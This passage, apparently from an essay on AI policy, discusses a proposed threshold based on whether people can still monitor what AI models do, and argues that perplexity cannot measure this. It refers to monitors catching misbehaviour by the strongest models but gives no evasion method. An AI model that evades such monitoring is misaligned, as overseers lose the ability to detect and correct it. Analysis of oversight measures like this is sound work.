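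Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity can't be used to determine that, because it measures only the model, not the people and tools that monitor it. To apply such a rule, a company would need to know how often its monitors catch misbehaviour by its strongest models, including the ones whose results Transluce may not publish.
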